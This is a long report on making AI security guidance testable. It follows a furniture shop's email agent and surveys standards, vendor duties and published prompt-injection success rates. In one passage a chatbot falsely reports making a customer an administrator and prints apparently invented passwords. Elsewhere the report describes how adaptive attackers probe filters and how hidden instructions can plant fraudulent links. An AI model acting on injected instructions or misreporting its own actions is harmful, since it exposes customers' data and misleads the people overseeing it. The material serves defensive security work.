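| Tests with no success | 95% upper bound | Successes this allows at 20 hostile messages a day |
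|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | More than one a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | One every five days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 50 days |
| 22,000 | 0.014% | One a year |

A program could generate 22,000 attacks, but the calculation would still be valid only if the test attacks were a random sample of those the shop will face, which they rarely are. If the tester wrote ten basic attacks and reworded each 30 times, and the wording made little difference, the test would effectively cover only ten attacks. The upper bound would then be 26%, or about five successes a day.

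An adaptive attacker violates the assumption because they choose each message according to what worked before. Suppose 0.3% of possible attacks get past the filter. A test of 300 randomly chosen attacks would include none of these about 41% of the time. An attacker who tried 20 new attacks a day would need about 17 days on average to find one that works, and could then send it again every day. Their success rate would rise from 0.3% to nearly 100% without any change to the filter.

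The shop's attacker also gets feedback, because every reply shows how the agent reacted. An attacker who can obtain the same model and filter can find a working attack before emailing the shop. A defence that looks strong against a fixed list of attacks can therefore fail against an attacker who adapts, as several did when Nasr and colleagues retested them.

A better test gives the tester a fixed number of attempts and lets them learn from each one. The shop might give the tester full knowledge of the filter, allow 2,000 attempts over a week, and record how many they needed before the first success. A result such as "first success after 140 attempts" describes how much work an attacker would have to do. Like the original test, it doesn't give a success rate for next month's email.

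A filter lowers that rate, but the gateway's limits make the rate much less important because they restrict what attackers gain by deceiving the model. Even if every injection succeeds, the gateway sends only one reply, to the address on file, with data from one customer's record.

The gateway is a simple form of what Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, a post on the software company's research blog, calls "damage containment".

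The gateway can also fail, through a programming error, a careless change to its settings or a stolen administrator password. But these failures are familiar, and once a programmer has fixed an error in the address check, an attacker can't exploit it again by rewording the same request.

Some attacks would still get through. A customer might talk the agent into promising a refund, or forward a message whose hidden instructions make the agent put a fraudulent link in its reply. The shop could require staff to approve refunds, and the gateway could remove links to other websites. A filter is useful against many of the remaining attacks, as long as nobody relies on it to protect the customer file.

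### Attempts to make guidance testable

Every company with an email agent could repeat this work, or others could do more of it for them. Researchers have tried to turn general advice into design rules, assessment procedures and rules that a computer can evaluate.

In 2024, developers had little guidance on how to build an AI component securely into a larger system. Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, found none in 42 documents from organisations that practitioners consult, including NIST, the NCSC and MITRE. They kept three of 1,161 academic articles, all literature reviews, and extracted 16 guidelines from them.

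A few of these would have helped the furniture shop. One is to add a switch that turns the AI's decisions into suggestions for a person to review, so the owner could restrict the agent to writing drafts during an incident. Another is to control who can use the AI component's output. Others were more about tidy engineering, such as avoiding several programming languages in one system. Only one of the 16, on providing enough computing power and memory, appeared in more than one of the three articles.

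Schneider and colleagues were surprised that none of the guidelines directly covered business logic, the part of a system that decides what to do with a model's output. In the furniture shop, the gateway is that part, and it provides most of the protection. OWASP's 2025 entry has since filled some of the gap. Their review collected advice but did not test whether developers could follow it or whether it stopped any attacks.

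*STRIDE-AI*, published in May 2026, adapts STRIDE, an established list of six types of software threat, to AI systems. In this version, "elevation of privilege", for example, covers bypassing a model's safety rules. In its procedure, the assessor defines the scope, lists the assets, models the threats, looks for vulnerabilities, attacks the system and reports the results. A web tool locks each step until the assessor has completed the previous one.

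The procedure scores each risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, both rated from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical, and 6 to 11 is medium.

The researchers tried the procedure on a chatbot much like the shop's agent. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts, ran each three times and counted an attack as successful if the chatbot left its assigned task, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. Attacks succeeded 80% of the time. The researchers then removed markup from retrieved documents and placed each email between markers that identified it as a customer's text. The success rate fell to 15% and the risk score from 20 to 10.

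That is a real improvement, but the remaining risk is still "medium" under the procedure. At 20 hostile messages a day, a 15% success rate would mean three successful attacks a day. A company that accepted every medium risk would put this chatbot into service, so the pass mark matters as much as the procedure.

The experiment was also small, covering one chatbot in a test environment. The paper does not report a second round in which an attacker who knew about the new markers tried to imitate them. Some of the published percentages cannot be exact, because each type of attack had 30 trials and no whole number out of 30 gives 85%, 75% or 15%. The researchers may have rounded to the nearest 5%.

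A test also has to define what counts as a success. In the published example, the chatbot says it has made an angry customer an administrator, then prints a list of user names and passwords. But the paper's description of the chatbot doesn't mention access to any user accounts, so the model may have invented the whole list. For an agent that can act, a test should check whether an account changed or an email was sent, because the model's own report is poor evidence of whether it acted.

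*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) goes further by turning the assessment into rules a program can run. An assessor inspects specified files and gives each control a score from 0 to 3. For rate limiting, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer organisation and 3 a limit that adapts to use. The program then calculates how feasible each attack technique in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue would be.

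The calculation starts with the strength of each mitigation:

strength = min(lowest score among the mandatory controls, highest score among the alternatives)

One missing mandatory control therefore reduces a mitigation's strength to zero, however good the other controls are. For example, if a company made access control and an audit trail mandatory for the same mitigation, excellent access control (3) with no audit trail (0) would give a strength of 0. When a mitigation that is essential against a technique has zero strength, the program gives the technique the highest feasibility level, 3. Somebody has to decide beforehand which controls are mandatory and which mitigations are essential.

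Huang and colleagues checked the program's logic with 302 automated proofs. These confirmed, among other things, that every possible set of scores produces a result and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look easier. The proofs show that the program applies its rules consistently, but not that an attack rated 3 is easy in practice, and the researchers did not attack any of the systems.

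The researchers applied the method to five open-source AI projects. The full scheme has 62 controls, but the assessors scored only the 15 they could judge from files in a public repository. None of the 15 was among the scheme's controls for language models, such as filtering inputs or reviewing plug-ins, so the assessment provides little information about prompt injection. The researchers also acknowledge that public files understate what an organisation does internally.

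In a simulation, they raised up to eight controls in each project to the top score. The overall index fell by between 7% and 18% in every project, but at least one technique in each stayed at the highest level because an essential safeguard was still missing. They also made two real changes, adding an automatically generated list of software components and a code scan to copies of two projects. In each copy, the rating of one technique out of 54 improved by one level. An effect this small is believable for two general measures, and the method was at least able to show it.

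The scores depended partly on human judgment, although the method is described as "deterministic". Two assessors independently scored 15 controls in two projects and gave the same score in 60% of cases. Nearly all the disagreements were by one level, and Huang and colleagues consider them unlikely to change the results much. But seven of the 12 disagreements were about whether a control deserved a zero, the score that can push a technique to the highest level. The results also depended on the choice of rules. When the researchers made every control mandatory, all five projects got the worst possible rating, and the simulated improvements made no difference.

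For access control, the permitted evidence was a project's documentation, so a clear description could earn points even if nobody had configured the running system that way. The furniture shop can test how the software behaves because it has access to its own gateway. A script could make the 40 forbidden requests before every release and stop the release if the gateway accepts one. That would be executable guidance for a single rule.

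### How the translation goes wrong

A shop can start from sound advice and still end up with a control that doesn't protect it. Most of these mistakes are easy to find if somebody looks for them:

- The policy takes the place of the setting. The shop writes "The agent follows the principle of least privilege", and an auditor reads the sentence and ticks the box. Asking to see a refused request would quickly reveal that nothing enforces it.

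- The limit is only in the prompt. "Never write to anyone except the customer" is an instruction to the model, which is the very component the attacker is trying to deceive.

- The shop relies on a filter alone. It may stop hundreds of crude attacks, and this makes the team more confident about giving the agent access to every record. The first attack that gets through then does far more damage.

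- The agent has another way out. OWASP warns about plug-ins that developers tried and abandoned but never removed, and about lookups that use an account with access to every user's files. The gateway's rules don't help if an old plug-in can send mail without it.

- A person approves everything without reading it, which is likely with 400 drafts a day. Sending only the 40 unusual drafts to staff gives them a reasonable chance of noticing a bad one.

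- The team chooses the pass mark after seeing the result. If a filter stops 285 of 300 attacks the day before launch, 95% can suddenly seem like a sensible target. At 20 hostile messages a day, it allows one success every day.

- The shop tests once. The agent passes in March, the supplier updates the model in May, and in June a developer adds a tool that issues refunds. By July, the test report describes a system that no longer exists.

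## What standards bodies can do to make guidance usable

The furniture shop had to choose its own settings, tests and pass marks because the published texts didn't supply them. Standards bodies could specify more of these, but each detail they add makes a text fit fewer systems and go out of date sooner.

### Specific text and general text

ETSI faced this choice when it wrote about APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software calls a model. Under EN 304 223, developers who offer an API to outside customers must apply controls against attacks through it. ETSI mentions limiting how often a customer can query the model, but gives no number.

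If ETSI had set a limit of 60 queries a minute, an auditor could check it in five minutes. But the limit would be generous for a chatbot and unworkable for a fraud detector that scores thousands of payments a minute, and ETSI would have to revise it whenever attackers learned to copy a model with fewer queries.

Standards bodies can avoid these problems by keeping their text general, but readers then have to work out how it applies to them. EN 304 223 has 72 numbered provisions. If 500 companies each need half a day per provision to decide what it means for their own systems, they spend 18,000 working days in total and still reach different answers. A guide that cut this time by a tenth would save 1,800 days, probably far more than it took to write.

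Guidance can also be specific about some things and general about others. ETSI recommends that developers record at least the source of public training data, such as the URL, and when they collected it. An auditor can check that record, and the recommendation will make sense for as long as developers train models on web pages. Advice on what to record and who is responsible tends to last much longer than advice that names a product or a threshold.

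### From the UK Code to a European standard

In DSIT's 2024 consultation, both supporters and critics of the draft Code asked for more detail. DSIT decided against adding sub-provisions (more detailed rules under each provision) because it did not want the Code to be prescriptive and because respondents had supported the existing level of detail. However, fewer than half had said the draft was detailed enough.

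DSIT put the detail in a separate implementation guide and commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology firm Kainos, to write it. DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed every draft, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page that carries both the code and the guide. Sotiropoulos also co-leads OWASP's Top 10 project, which may explain why the guide relies on that list in its advice on chatbots.

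A separate guide lets DSIT update the examples without revising the Code, and lets a company with a better method ignore them. The drawback is that an auditor can't require anyone to follow the examples.

DSIT also edited the Code, replacing "data controllers" with "data custodians" because "controller" already has a meaning in data protection law. It added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models, and a scope section and glossary that brought the text closer to the structure of a standard. These changes probably helped ETSI's committee more than they helped engineers.

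DSIT then took both documents to ETSI, arguing that industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. It did turn out to be fast:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May to August 2024 | DSIT consults on the draft Code |
| January 2025 | DSIT publishes the revised Code and the guide |
| April 2025 | ETSI publishes a technical specification based on the Code (TS 104 223) |
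| September to December 2025 | National standards organisations review and vote on a European standard |
| December 2025 | ETSI publishes the standard (EN 304 223) |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for countries to adopt it and withdraw conflicting national standards |

ETSI (2025) counted 72 "trackable principles" in the April specification. The December standard has more authority but also has 72 provisions, of which 49 contain a requirement and 23 contain only recommendations. Four of the six provisions on testing contain only recommendations, as do three of the four on monitoring. Some respondents to the UK consultation had found the testing provisions too prescriptive, so the softer wording may be a deliberate compromise. It still leaves practitioners with few firm requirements for testing and monitoring, where they need them.

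*Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post by DSIT official Hall written while the standard was in preparation, describes the standard's requirements as clear and testable. Some are, since an auditor can easily check whether a developer has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. But the provision on withstanding adversarial attacks still leaves the choice of test to the reader.

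ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a method for checking conformity automatically and continuously, on the grounds that one-off audits no longer suffice for systems that keep changing. A planned report on generative AI, TR 104 159, is supposed to be more prescriptive where necessary, but ETSI (2026) lists its subjects as deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright. Only confidentiality clearly concerns protecting an AI system from attack, so the report may not be much help to a company with an email agent.

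The UK Code no longer matches the ETSI standard that succeeded it, although DSIT had promised to make the Code and the guide mirror ETSI's texts. In January 2026, techUK wrote that the Code would soon match the new standard, but in July DSIT still described the update as coming shortly. A British company reading the Code and the standard that summer had to work out for itself whether the differences mattered.

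Some evidence suggests that people use these texts, but it comes mainly from companies that sell security services. In DSIT's survey of 50 such companies, 16% (about eight) said they referred to the Code when dealing with clients, and 14% (about seven) said the same of the ETSI standard. The survey ran from late November 2025 to the end of January 2026. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December and announced it on 14 January, so some respondents who said they knew it were probably thinking of the April specification or a draft.

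An account from a system operator would be more useful, especially if it listed the hours spent on each provision and which provisions proved unworkable, but no such account appears to be public.

Many organisations may never have opened any of these documents. In a poll of 681 European professionals, ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* (2026) found that 26% of organisations followed no framework. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*, an account of a workshop on the UK Code, reports that many organisations, including some already using AI, had little awareness of AI-specific risks. A better implementation guide won't help them until a customer, regulator or insurer gives them a reason to read it.

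### NIST's overlays and ISO's slower route

NIST began with its broad AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now working towards specific controls. The Cyber AI Profile relates AI to the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, and the control overlays should list actual safeguards. According to *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, NIST intends the overlays to complement the Profile and support adoption of the risk-management framework.

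In its August 2025 announcement, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, NIST proposed overlays, which are "fully-specified" sets of controls, for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The overlays are therefore the part of NIST's advice most likely to answer the complaint that it is too abstract.

Feedback led NIST to develop its overlays for one use of AI at a time, starting with predictive AI, which covers systems such as those that score loan applications. NIST said in its FAQ that it aimed to release the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the annotated outline it issued in January, NIST (2026) asked reviewers to comment on the overlays' structure and level of detail. Initial feedback was due by 13 February, according to NIST's project page. The fiscal year ended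 on 30 September without a complete draft.

Predictive AI is a sensible place to test the format because researchers have studied attacks on it for longer. But companies that use agents will have to wait longer for their overlays.

The Cyber AI Profile is further along but less specific. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and scheduled a workshop on it for 14 January 2026. It also issued a request for information on agent security in 2026. In November it released the draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, which it intends as a common language for later standards and practice guides. Agreeing on terms before writing controls makes sense, but it means that companies deploying agents now get names for attacks before they get recommended settings.

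Even finished overlays will leave companies a lot of freedom, because NIST tells organisations to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them. That suits a small company, but two suppliers could both claim to use the overlay for agents and have hardly any controls in common. A customer would need to ask each supplier which controls it left out and why.

ISO/IEC 27090 took longer than the UK and ETSI texts. It was still at the preparatory stage in March 2023, and ISO and IEC published it in October 2026. In the meantime, companies started connecting language models to their mail and databases. A committee that works at this pace has good reason to describe threats and general types of mitigation, because any specific defence in its first draft could be obsolete by publication.

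### Counting gaps in the documents

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) attempts to measure how much official texts leave out. Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data-protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI. They recorded a "security concern" wherever following a recommendation as written could weaken security. Four industry experts then checked the findings.

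The researchers rated each concern's probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and its severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic), and combined the two into a risk score. They also assigned each concern one of four root causes: vulnerable data, a control that nobody could enforce, a process with missing steps, or ambiguous wording.

An analysis of the NIST framework, the ICO toolkit and ALTAI found 136 concerns. By its measures, the NIST framework left 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the ICO toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved. ALTAI had the highest score for exposure to attack, at 0.51.

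The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The count is therefore fairly repeatable, but readers can agree that a sentence is vague without knowing whether the vagueness ever hurt anyone. The researchers estimated the probabilities and severities themselves and did not compare attacks on organisations that followed the documents with attacks on those that didn't, so a score of 0.51 doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

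The paper's average scores for root causes may also reflect only how many root-cause categories the researchers used for each document. The paper defines a root cause's score as its share of a document's total risk. These shares add up to 1, so the average is always 0.25 with four root causes and 0.33 with three, whatever the document contains. The paper reports averages of 0.25 for the NIST and ICO documents and 0.33 for ALTAI, and presents them as evidence that poor implementation guidance and under-defined processes are major causes of risk.

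Another limitation is that none of the three documents is mainly about security. ALTAI promotes trustworthy AI, and the ICO toolkit protects people's data rights. The researchers acknowledge this and say they are really criticising the mismatch between what the documents cover and how organisations use them. That criticism is reasonable, since most organisations in the IANS survey had aligned with the NIST framework. But the audit provides no evidence about texts written for AI security, such as EN 304 223, which did not exist at the time.

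Digital compliance standards outside AI have similar gaps. The paper cites an earlier audit that found 148 issues in three of them. The two totals aren't directly comparable because the documents differ in length and purpose, but they suggest that people who write compliance documents often leave out what readers need, whatever the technology.

The reading method is still worth copying. Before publishing a draft, a standards body could ask five engineers to mark every sentence they wouldn't know how to carry out. If four of them mark the same sentence, the committee has enough reason to rewrite it without calculating a risk score.

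### Whether AI needs separate guidance

Some experts and companies think much of this new guidance is unnecessary. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, argues that AI is essentially software, so measures for securing software can carry over to it. General standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, could reduce some of the risks if somebody explained how to apply them to AI.

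A company that follows ISO/IEC 27001 should already have controls for access, incidents and suppliers. On this view, it needs a short explanation of how those controls apply to models and training data, not a second security programme.

Bezombes and colleagues also cautioned that the right measures depend on an analysis of each system, and that research on some defences was not mature enough for a standard. Existing standards also seemed to lack ways to trace where data and AI components came from or to measure robustness.

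The report predates most of today's agents, but its argument fits the furniture shop quite well. The shop's control consists mainly of restricted permissions, a log and a named owner, which a security team would recognise. The test is less familiar, because the tester must assume the attacker fully controls the model. Scott Cadzow later chaired the ETSI committee responsible for EN 304 223, a standard compatible with the 2023 argument because much of it applies ordinary security practices to AI.

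techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, made a similar case to the UK government. It reported that most members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to encourage companies to apply existing standards first, and then to identify where AI needed more. techUK also warned that following both the new code and a separate one for software vendors would take significant effort.

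Technology companies have an interest in fewer codes, but a company can easily check the objection by comparing the two codes and counting the duties that appear in both.

*AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) partly tests whether AI security needs its own structure. Farinha built a model of secure software engineering from a practical manual and divided it into ten domains, such as supply chain, identity and logging. Farinha then compared the model with 31 outside sources, ten of them about AI systems or agents. The comparison led Farinha to add five objectives and widen one domain, but not to add a new domain.

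This supports the view that AI security fits under existing headings. It is weaker evidence that existing advice is enough, because a heading such as "Input and output data safety" can cover prompt injection without any instructions for preventing it. Farinha also compared five of the AI sources with the model mainly by text similarity, a looser method than the row-by-row mapping used for the other five. The model leaves out staff training and supplier contracts, which matter a lot to a company that buys its AI.

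The disagreement is largely about how much readers can work out for themselves. An experienced security engineer who reads "limit access" may think of a gateway like the furniture shop's without help. The start-up employees Bieringer and colleagues interviewed often confused attacks on models with ordinary attacks, so they would probably need the guidance to explain how it applies to AI.

A short supplement to existing standards would serve both groups. It could cover what general standards tend to miss, such as where training data came from, when to retest after a model update and how to test against an adaptive attacker. NIST's overlays take this approach, as does ETSI's *Critical Security Controls for Effective Cyber Defence; Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2025), which applies an existing list of controls to AI.

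### Comparing the remedies

A publisher can make its advice easier to use in several ways, whether the advice is separate or a supplement. Each solves a different problem, so the publisher should find out what is stopping readers from using the advice before paying for any of them.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Guides by role and size | Readers can't tell which advice applies to them | More versions to keep consistent |
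| Reference configurations | The advice is too abstract to act on | They age quickly and fit few systems |
| Dated revisions | The advice is out of date | Each change makes work for everyone who relies on the text |
| Mappings | Several documents repeat each other | A link can hide real differences |
| Pilots before publication | The publisher doesn't know where readers get stuck | Publication takes longer |

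Separate guides for each role save readers time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives advice on each control in its AI Controls Matrix for companies that develop, train and distribute models, so the furniture shop can ignore the whole document. ETSI's EN 304 223 is harder to divide by role because it addresses most of its principles to developers and system operators together.

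Size also matters, because a firm of ten people may have the same role as a bank but can't start on 72 provisions at once. DSIT wrote its guide with small and medium-sized companies particularly in mind, and one of its four example cases is a small organisation. A small firm would also benefit from a recommended order, such as an inventory in the first week, permissions in the second and logging in the third. But the publisher has to limit the number of versions, because three roles and three sizes would make nine guides, and a change to one provision could mean editing all nine.

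Reference configurations, which are complete working examples with settings, test scripts and expected results, would help most with the work the shop had to do. ETSI is unlikely to publish one for a named mail system, because it states in the standard that it makes no recommendation about products, services or vendors. It could still publish the parts that don't depend on a product, such as the gateway design, the 40 forbidden requests and the pass mark, and vendors could add the settings for their own products.

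A publisher could also format requirements so that software can select the ones relevant to a task. Farinha reports that when a code generator received the security requirements for its task, its pass rate on one benchmark's security tests rose from 77.4% to 93.0%. The experiment tested AI writing ordinary software, not ways to protect AI from attack, but it suggests that a few relevant requirements supplied during the work can be more useful than a long document that people have to remember to consult.

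Dated revisions let readers see how old the advice is. NIST puts the year in the identifier of each edition of its attack taxonomy, so a reader can see whether a document relies on an old one. For example, ETSI published EN 304 223 in December 2025 with a reference to the 2023 edition, although NIST had issued the next one that March. The reference is optional, so this doesn't affect conformance, but a practitioner who followed the reference would miss two years of research.

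The case for frequent revision is strong. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Participants in the workshop on the UK Code noted that even a year-old risk assessment might be outdated.

European standards are slow to revise. EN 304 223 needed a three-month approval procedure, and countries then had more than nine months to adopt it. Details that will change soon therefore belong in a companion document such as TR 104 128, which ETSI can revise without national adoption. Each recommendation in that document could include the date it was last tested and the date its next test is due.

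Mappings between documents address the complaint that they repeat each other. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities in generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks. ETSI (2025) has compared the EU's AI Act with its own work programme. NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, list further mappings as planned research.

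A shared list of vulnerabilities is a practical starting point because comparing 25 frameworks with it takes 25 comparisons, rather than the 300 needed to compare every pair. Farinha first tried to compare the manual directly with each outside source, but gave up because the sources divided the subject differently.

Mappings also need maintenance. By the time Farinha's paper appeared, several of the mapped sources, including SP 800-53, had new versions. A link between two provisions on logging may mean only that both mention logs, so Farinha records how strong each link is and gives a short reason for it. Without that information, a company could wrongly assume that meeting one standard also satisfies the other.

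Pilots are the best way to find out where readers get stuck, because participants try to follow the draft instead of just reading it and giving opinions, as they would in a consultation. Pye Tait Consulting, which carried out DSIT's survey of security companies, first tried one of its two questionnaires on 12 companies and refined it after their feedback. A standards body could test its provisions the same way.

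Even a small pilot would catch the worst problems. If a provision defeats a share q of organisations, the chance that at least one of n pilot organisations gets stuck on it is

1 − (1 − q)^n

A pilot with 12 organisations has a 93% chance of exposing a provision that one organisation in five cannot implement, and a 72% chance if the figure is one in ten. Volunteers are likely to be better prepared than most, so the publisher should recruit some small firms and pay them for their time. It should also ask participants to record where they stopped and why.

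## What vendors and AI developers can do

The furniture shop could limit what its email agent reads and sends, but it could not change the model it rents, however good the standard it followed. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models sold as a service, 50 of which proposed defences. Customers could deploy 20 of these defences themselves, including filters, permission rules for agents, and tools that remove names from a prompt before sending it. The other 30 work only if the company that trains or hosts the model installs them.

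### Who does what

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) calls for exactly one accountable party for each component of an AI system. In one of its examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a company's chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for keeping its customers' processes apart, and the chatbot's developer for checking inputs and limiting access to data. The company that deploys the chatbot has to decide which data the chatbot may use and how to respond to incidents.

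The furniture shop is both developer and system operator, so it would bear most of the responsibility for a leak. That seems fair, since its gateway could have prevented it.

CoSAI does not always follow its own rule. For a customer that rents only computing power, its summary matrix labels the application layer both "Customer-owned" and "Provider-managed", which are mutually exclusive by CoSAI's own definitions, though the appendix is clearer. CoSAI also leaves the consequences of failure to laws and contracts, so a customer needs to settle those consequences before signing.

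The table below compares using a model through a vendor's interface with running one on the customer's own machines. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes and that vendors charge for.

| Task | Hosted model | Model the customer runs | What the customer cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist attacks | Vendor | Whoever trained the model | Usually the training data, in both cases |
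| Supplying the agreed model | Vendor | Customer, who can compare the file with a published hash | Hosted: which model answered |
| Keeping users' data apart on shared machines | Vendor | Customer | Hosted: whether the separation works |
| Counting tokens for the bill | Vendor | Does not arise | Hosted: tokens the vendor does not show |
| Setting prompts, data connections and permissions | Customer | Customer | Nothing, if it built the agent |
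| Logging the agent's actions | Customer for its own tools, vendor for tools it hosts | Customer | Hosted: anything the vendor does not record or release |
| Updating the model | Vendor | Customer | Hosted: unannounced changes |

With a finished product, such as an assistant in an office suite, the vendor also designs the prompts and connections. The customer controls only the settings, its data and its users. A company that buys access through a reseller must also take the reseller's word for which model the service uses.

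Microsoft recommends starting with finished products such as its Copilot assistants, because they require the least responsibility and expertise from the customer. This is sensible advice for a ten-person firm, but it also promotes Microsoft's own products and moves more of the work to where the customer cannot inspect it.

### What the frameworks do not let customers verify

Zhou and colleagues use the term "service integrity" for a customer getting the model and the bill it agreed to. For every request x, it requires that

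D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε and c(x) = π(τ(x))

S(x) is the distribution of answers the service gives, and M*(x) is the distribution the agreed model would give. D measures how far apart they are, and ε allows for harmless variation between machines. In the second condition, c(x) is the amount billed, τ(x) is the number of tokens actually used, and π is the published pricing formula. The definition also rules out model files that run undeclared code.

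The researchers compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations against six security goals, including service integrity. The groups were OWASP's 2025 list, MITRE's ATLAS, two Cloud Security Alliance documents, NIST's risk-management framework and its generative AI profile, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act, and Chinese rules on generative AI. Some of these address malicious model files, but none gives customers a right to check which model answered them or whether the token count on the bill is correct.

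The comparison leaves out ETSI's EN 304 223, whose rule on publishing hashes helps someone who downloads a model but not someone who receives only its answers.

Some evidence suggests that the gap matters in practice. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of nine companies hosting Meta's openly available Llama models, in which 11 of 31 endpoints produced a different distribution of answers from the published weights. The hosts may have compressed the models to save money. But if a vendor substitutes another model, the customer's security tests no longer apply to the system it is using. The furniture shop's gateway would still enforce its limits, but the shop would have to retest anything that depends on the model's behaviour.

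Another audit that year found that seven of 17 commercial providers shared a cache of recent prompts between users. With a shared cache, a request that begins like another customer's recent prompt gets a faster reply, so an attacker can guess how that prompt begins and check the guess by timing the response. Providers may have changed their systems since, but a customer cannot easily find out.

Customers can run one check on service integrity without the vendor's help. They send the same prompts to the service and to a copy of the published model, then test whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77%, so it would typically detect a distortion about three times in four.

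The check needs public weights. With a closed model, the customer can only compare today's answers with samples it collected earlier. The furniture shop could still use that comparison to decide when to repeat its tests, but not to verify its bill. Customers also pay for the hidden tokens that reasoning models produce, often more than ten times as many as in the visible answer. If the bill for a 500-token answer shows 5,500 tokens, the customer cannot tell whether the model used the other 5,000.

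Vendors could offer customers better proof of what software is running. Some chips can isolate a running model and issue a signed statement identifying that software. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, this isolation adds less than 7% overhead for most language-model queries, but customers cannot switch it on or verify the statement unless the provider lets them. Purely cryptographic protection is much slower, and one protocol needed about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters. Signed statements are therefore a more realistic requirement to include in a standard or a large customer's contract.

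### Settings, logs and working examples

A safe default protects customers who never open the settings page. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Making the restricted version the default is a good principle, but these safeguards mainly stop people from misusing the model against others. A similar default for the furniture shop would be an agent that starts with read-only access and cannot send mail until somebody turns that on. Microsoft's hosted OpenAI service has a built-in safety system, which is closer to what the shop needs, though such filters can fail against an adaptive attacker.

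Vendors should state which protections are in the model and which are in the application around it. For example, Anthropic found in its tests of Mythos 5.1 that safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat service, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A developer who builds a separate application writes a different system prompt and may lose that benefit.

A default spending limit would also help. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers hid decoy puzzles in text that reasoning models retrieved. The models gave the same answers but took up to 46 times as long, and the customer may have to pay for the extra tokens. Three of the seven groups of frameworks list attacks that run up costs, but none of the 50 defences targets them.

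CoSAI says logs of an agent's work should contain the agent's identity and session, every tool call with its parameters, messages between agents, human overrides, and attempts to cross a boundary. They should also include the model's reasoning "if available", which depends on the vendor when the model is hosted.

The furniture shop can record everything that passes through its gateway. But if an agent browses the web with the vendor's own tools, only the vendor can supply that part of the log, so it should let the shop export it. A complete log will also contain customers' emails. CoSAI therefore wants platform providers to let their customers control how long logs are kept, and Rubrik Zero Labs recommends a redacted history.

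Vendors are also better placed than ETSI to publish reference configurations for particular products. Under the heading "Configure before customize", Microsoft mostly steers customers towards a product it has already configured. A customer building its own agent needs something it can copy, such as a settings file with a set of forbidden requests and the expected refusals. The vendor would know in advance when a redesign would break the file, and could update the file and the product together.

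### Prompt-injection results with the method stated

Anthropic's published results show why a single success rate for prompt injection can mislead. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card (a developer's account of a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by where the agent works, how many attempts the attacker has and whether safeguards are on. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

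The number of attempts is especially important. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a test by the security company Gray Swan:

| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The last column comes from the formula 1 − (1 − 0.047)^n. The reported rate rises more slowly, probably because some test cases were much harder to break than others. A customer cannot work out the reported rates for more attempts from the first row, so vendors need to publish results for several attempt counts.

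Later models did much better. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. But by the calculation used for the shop's filter, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks.

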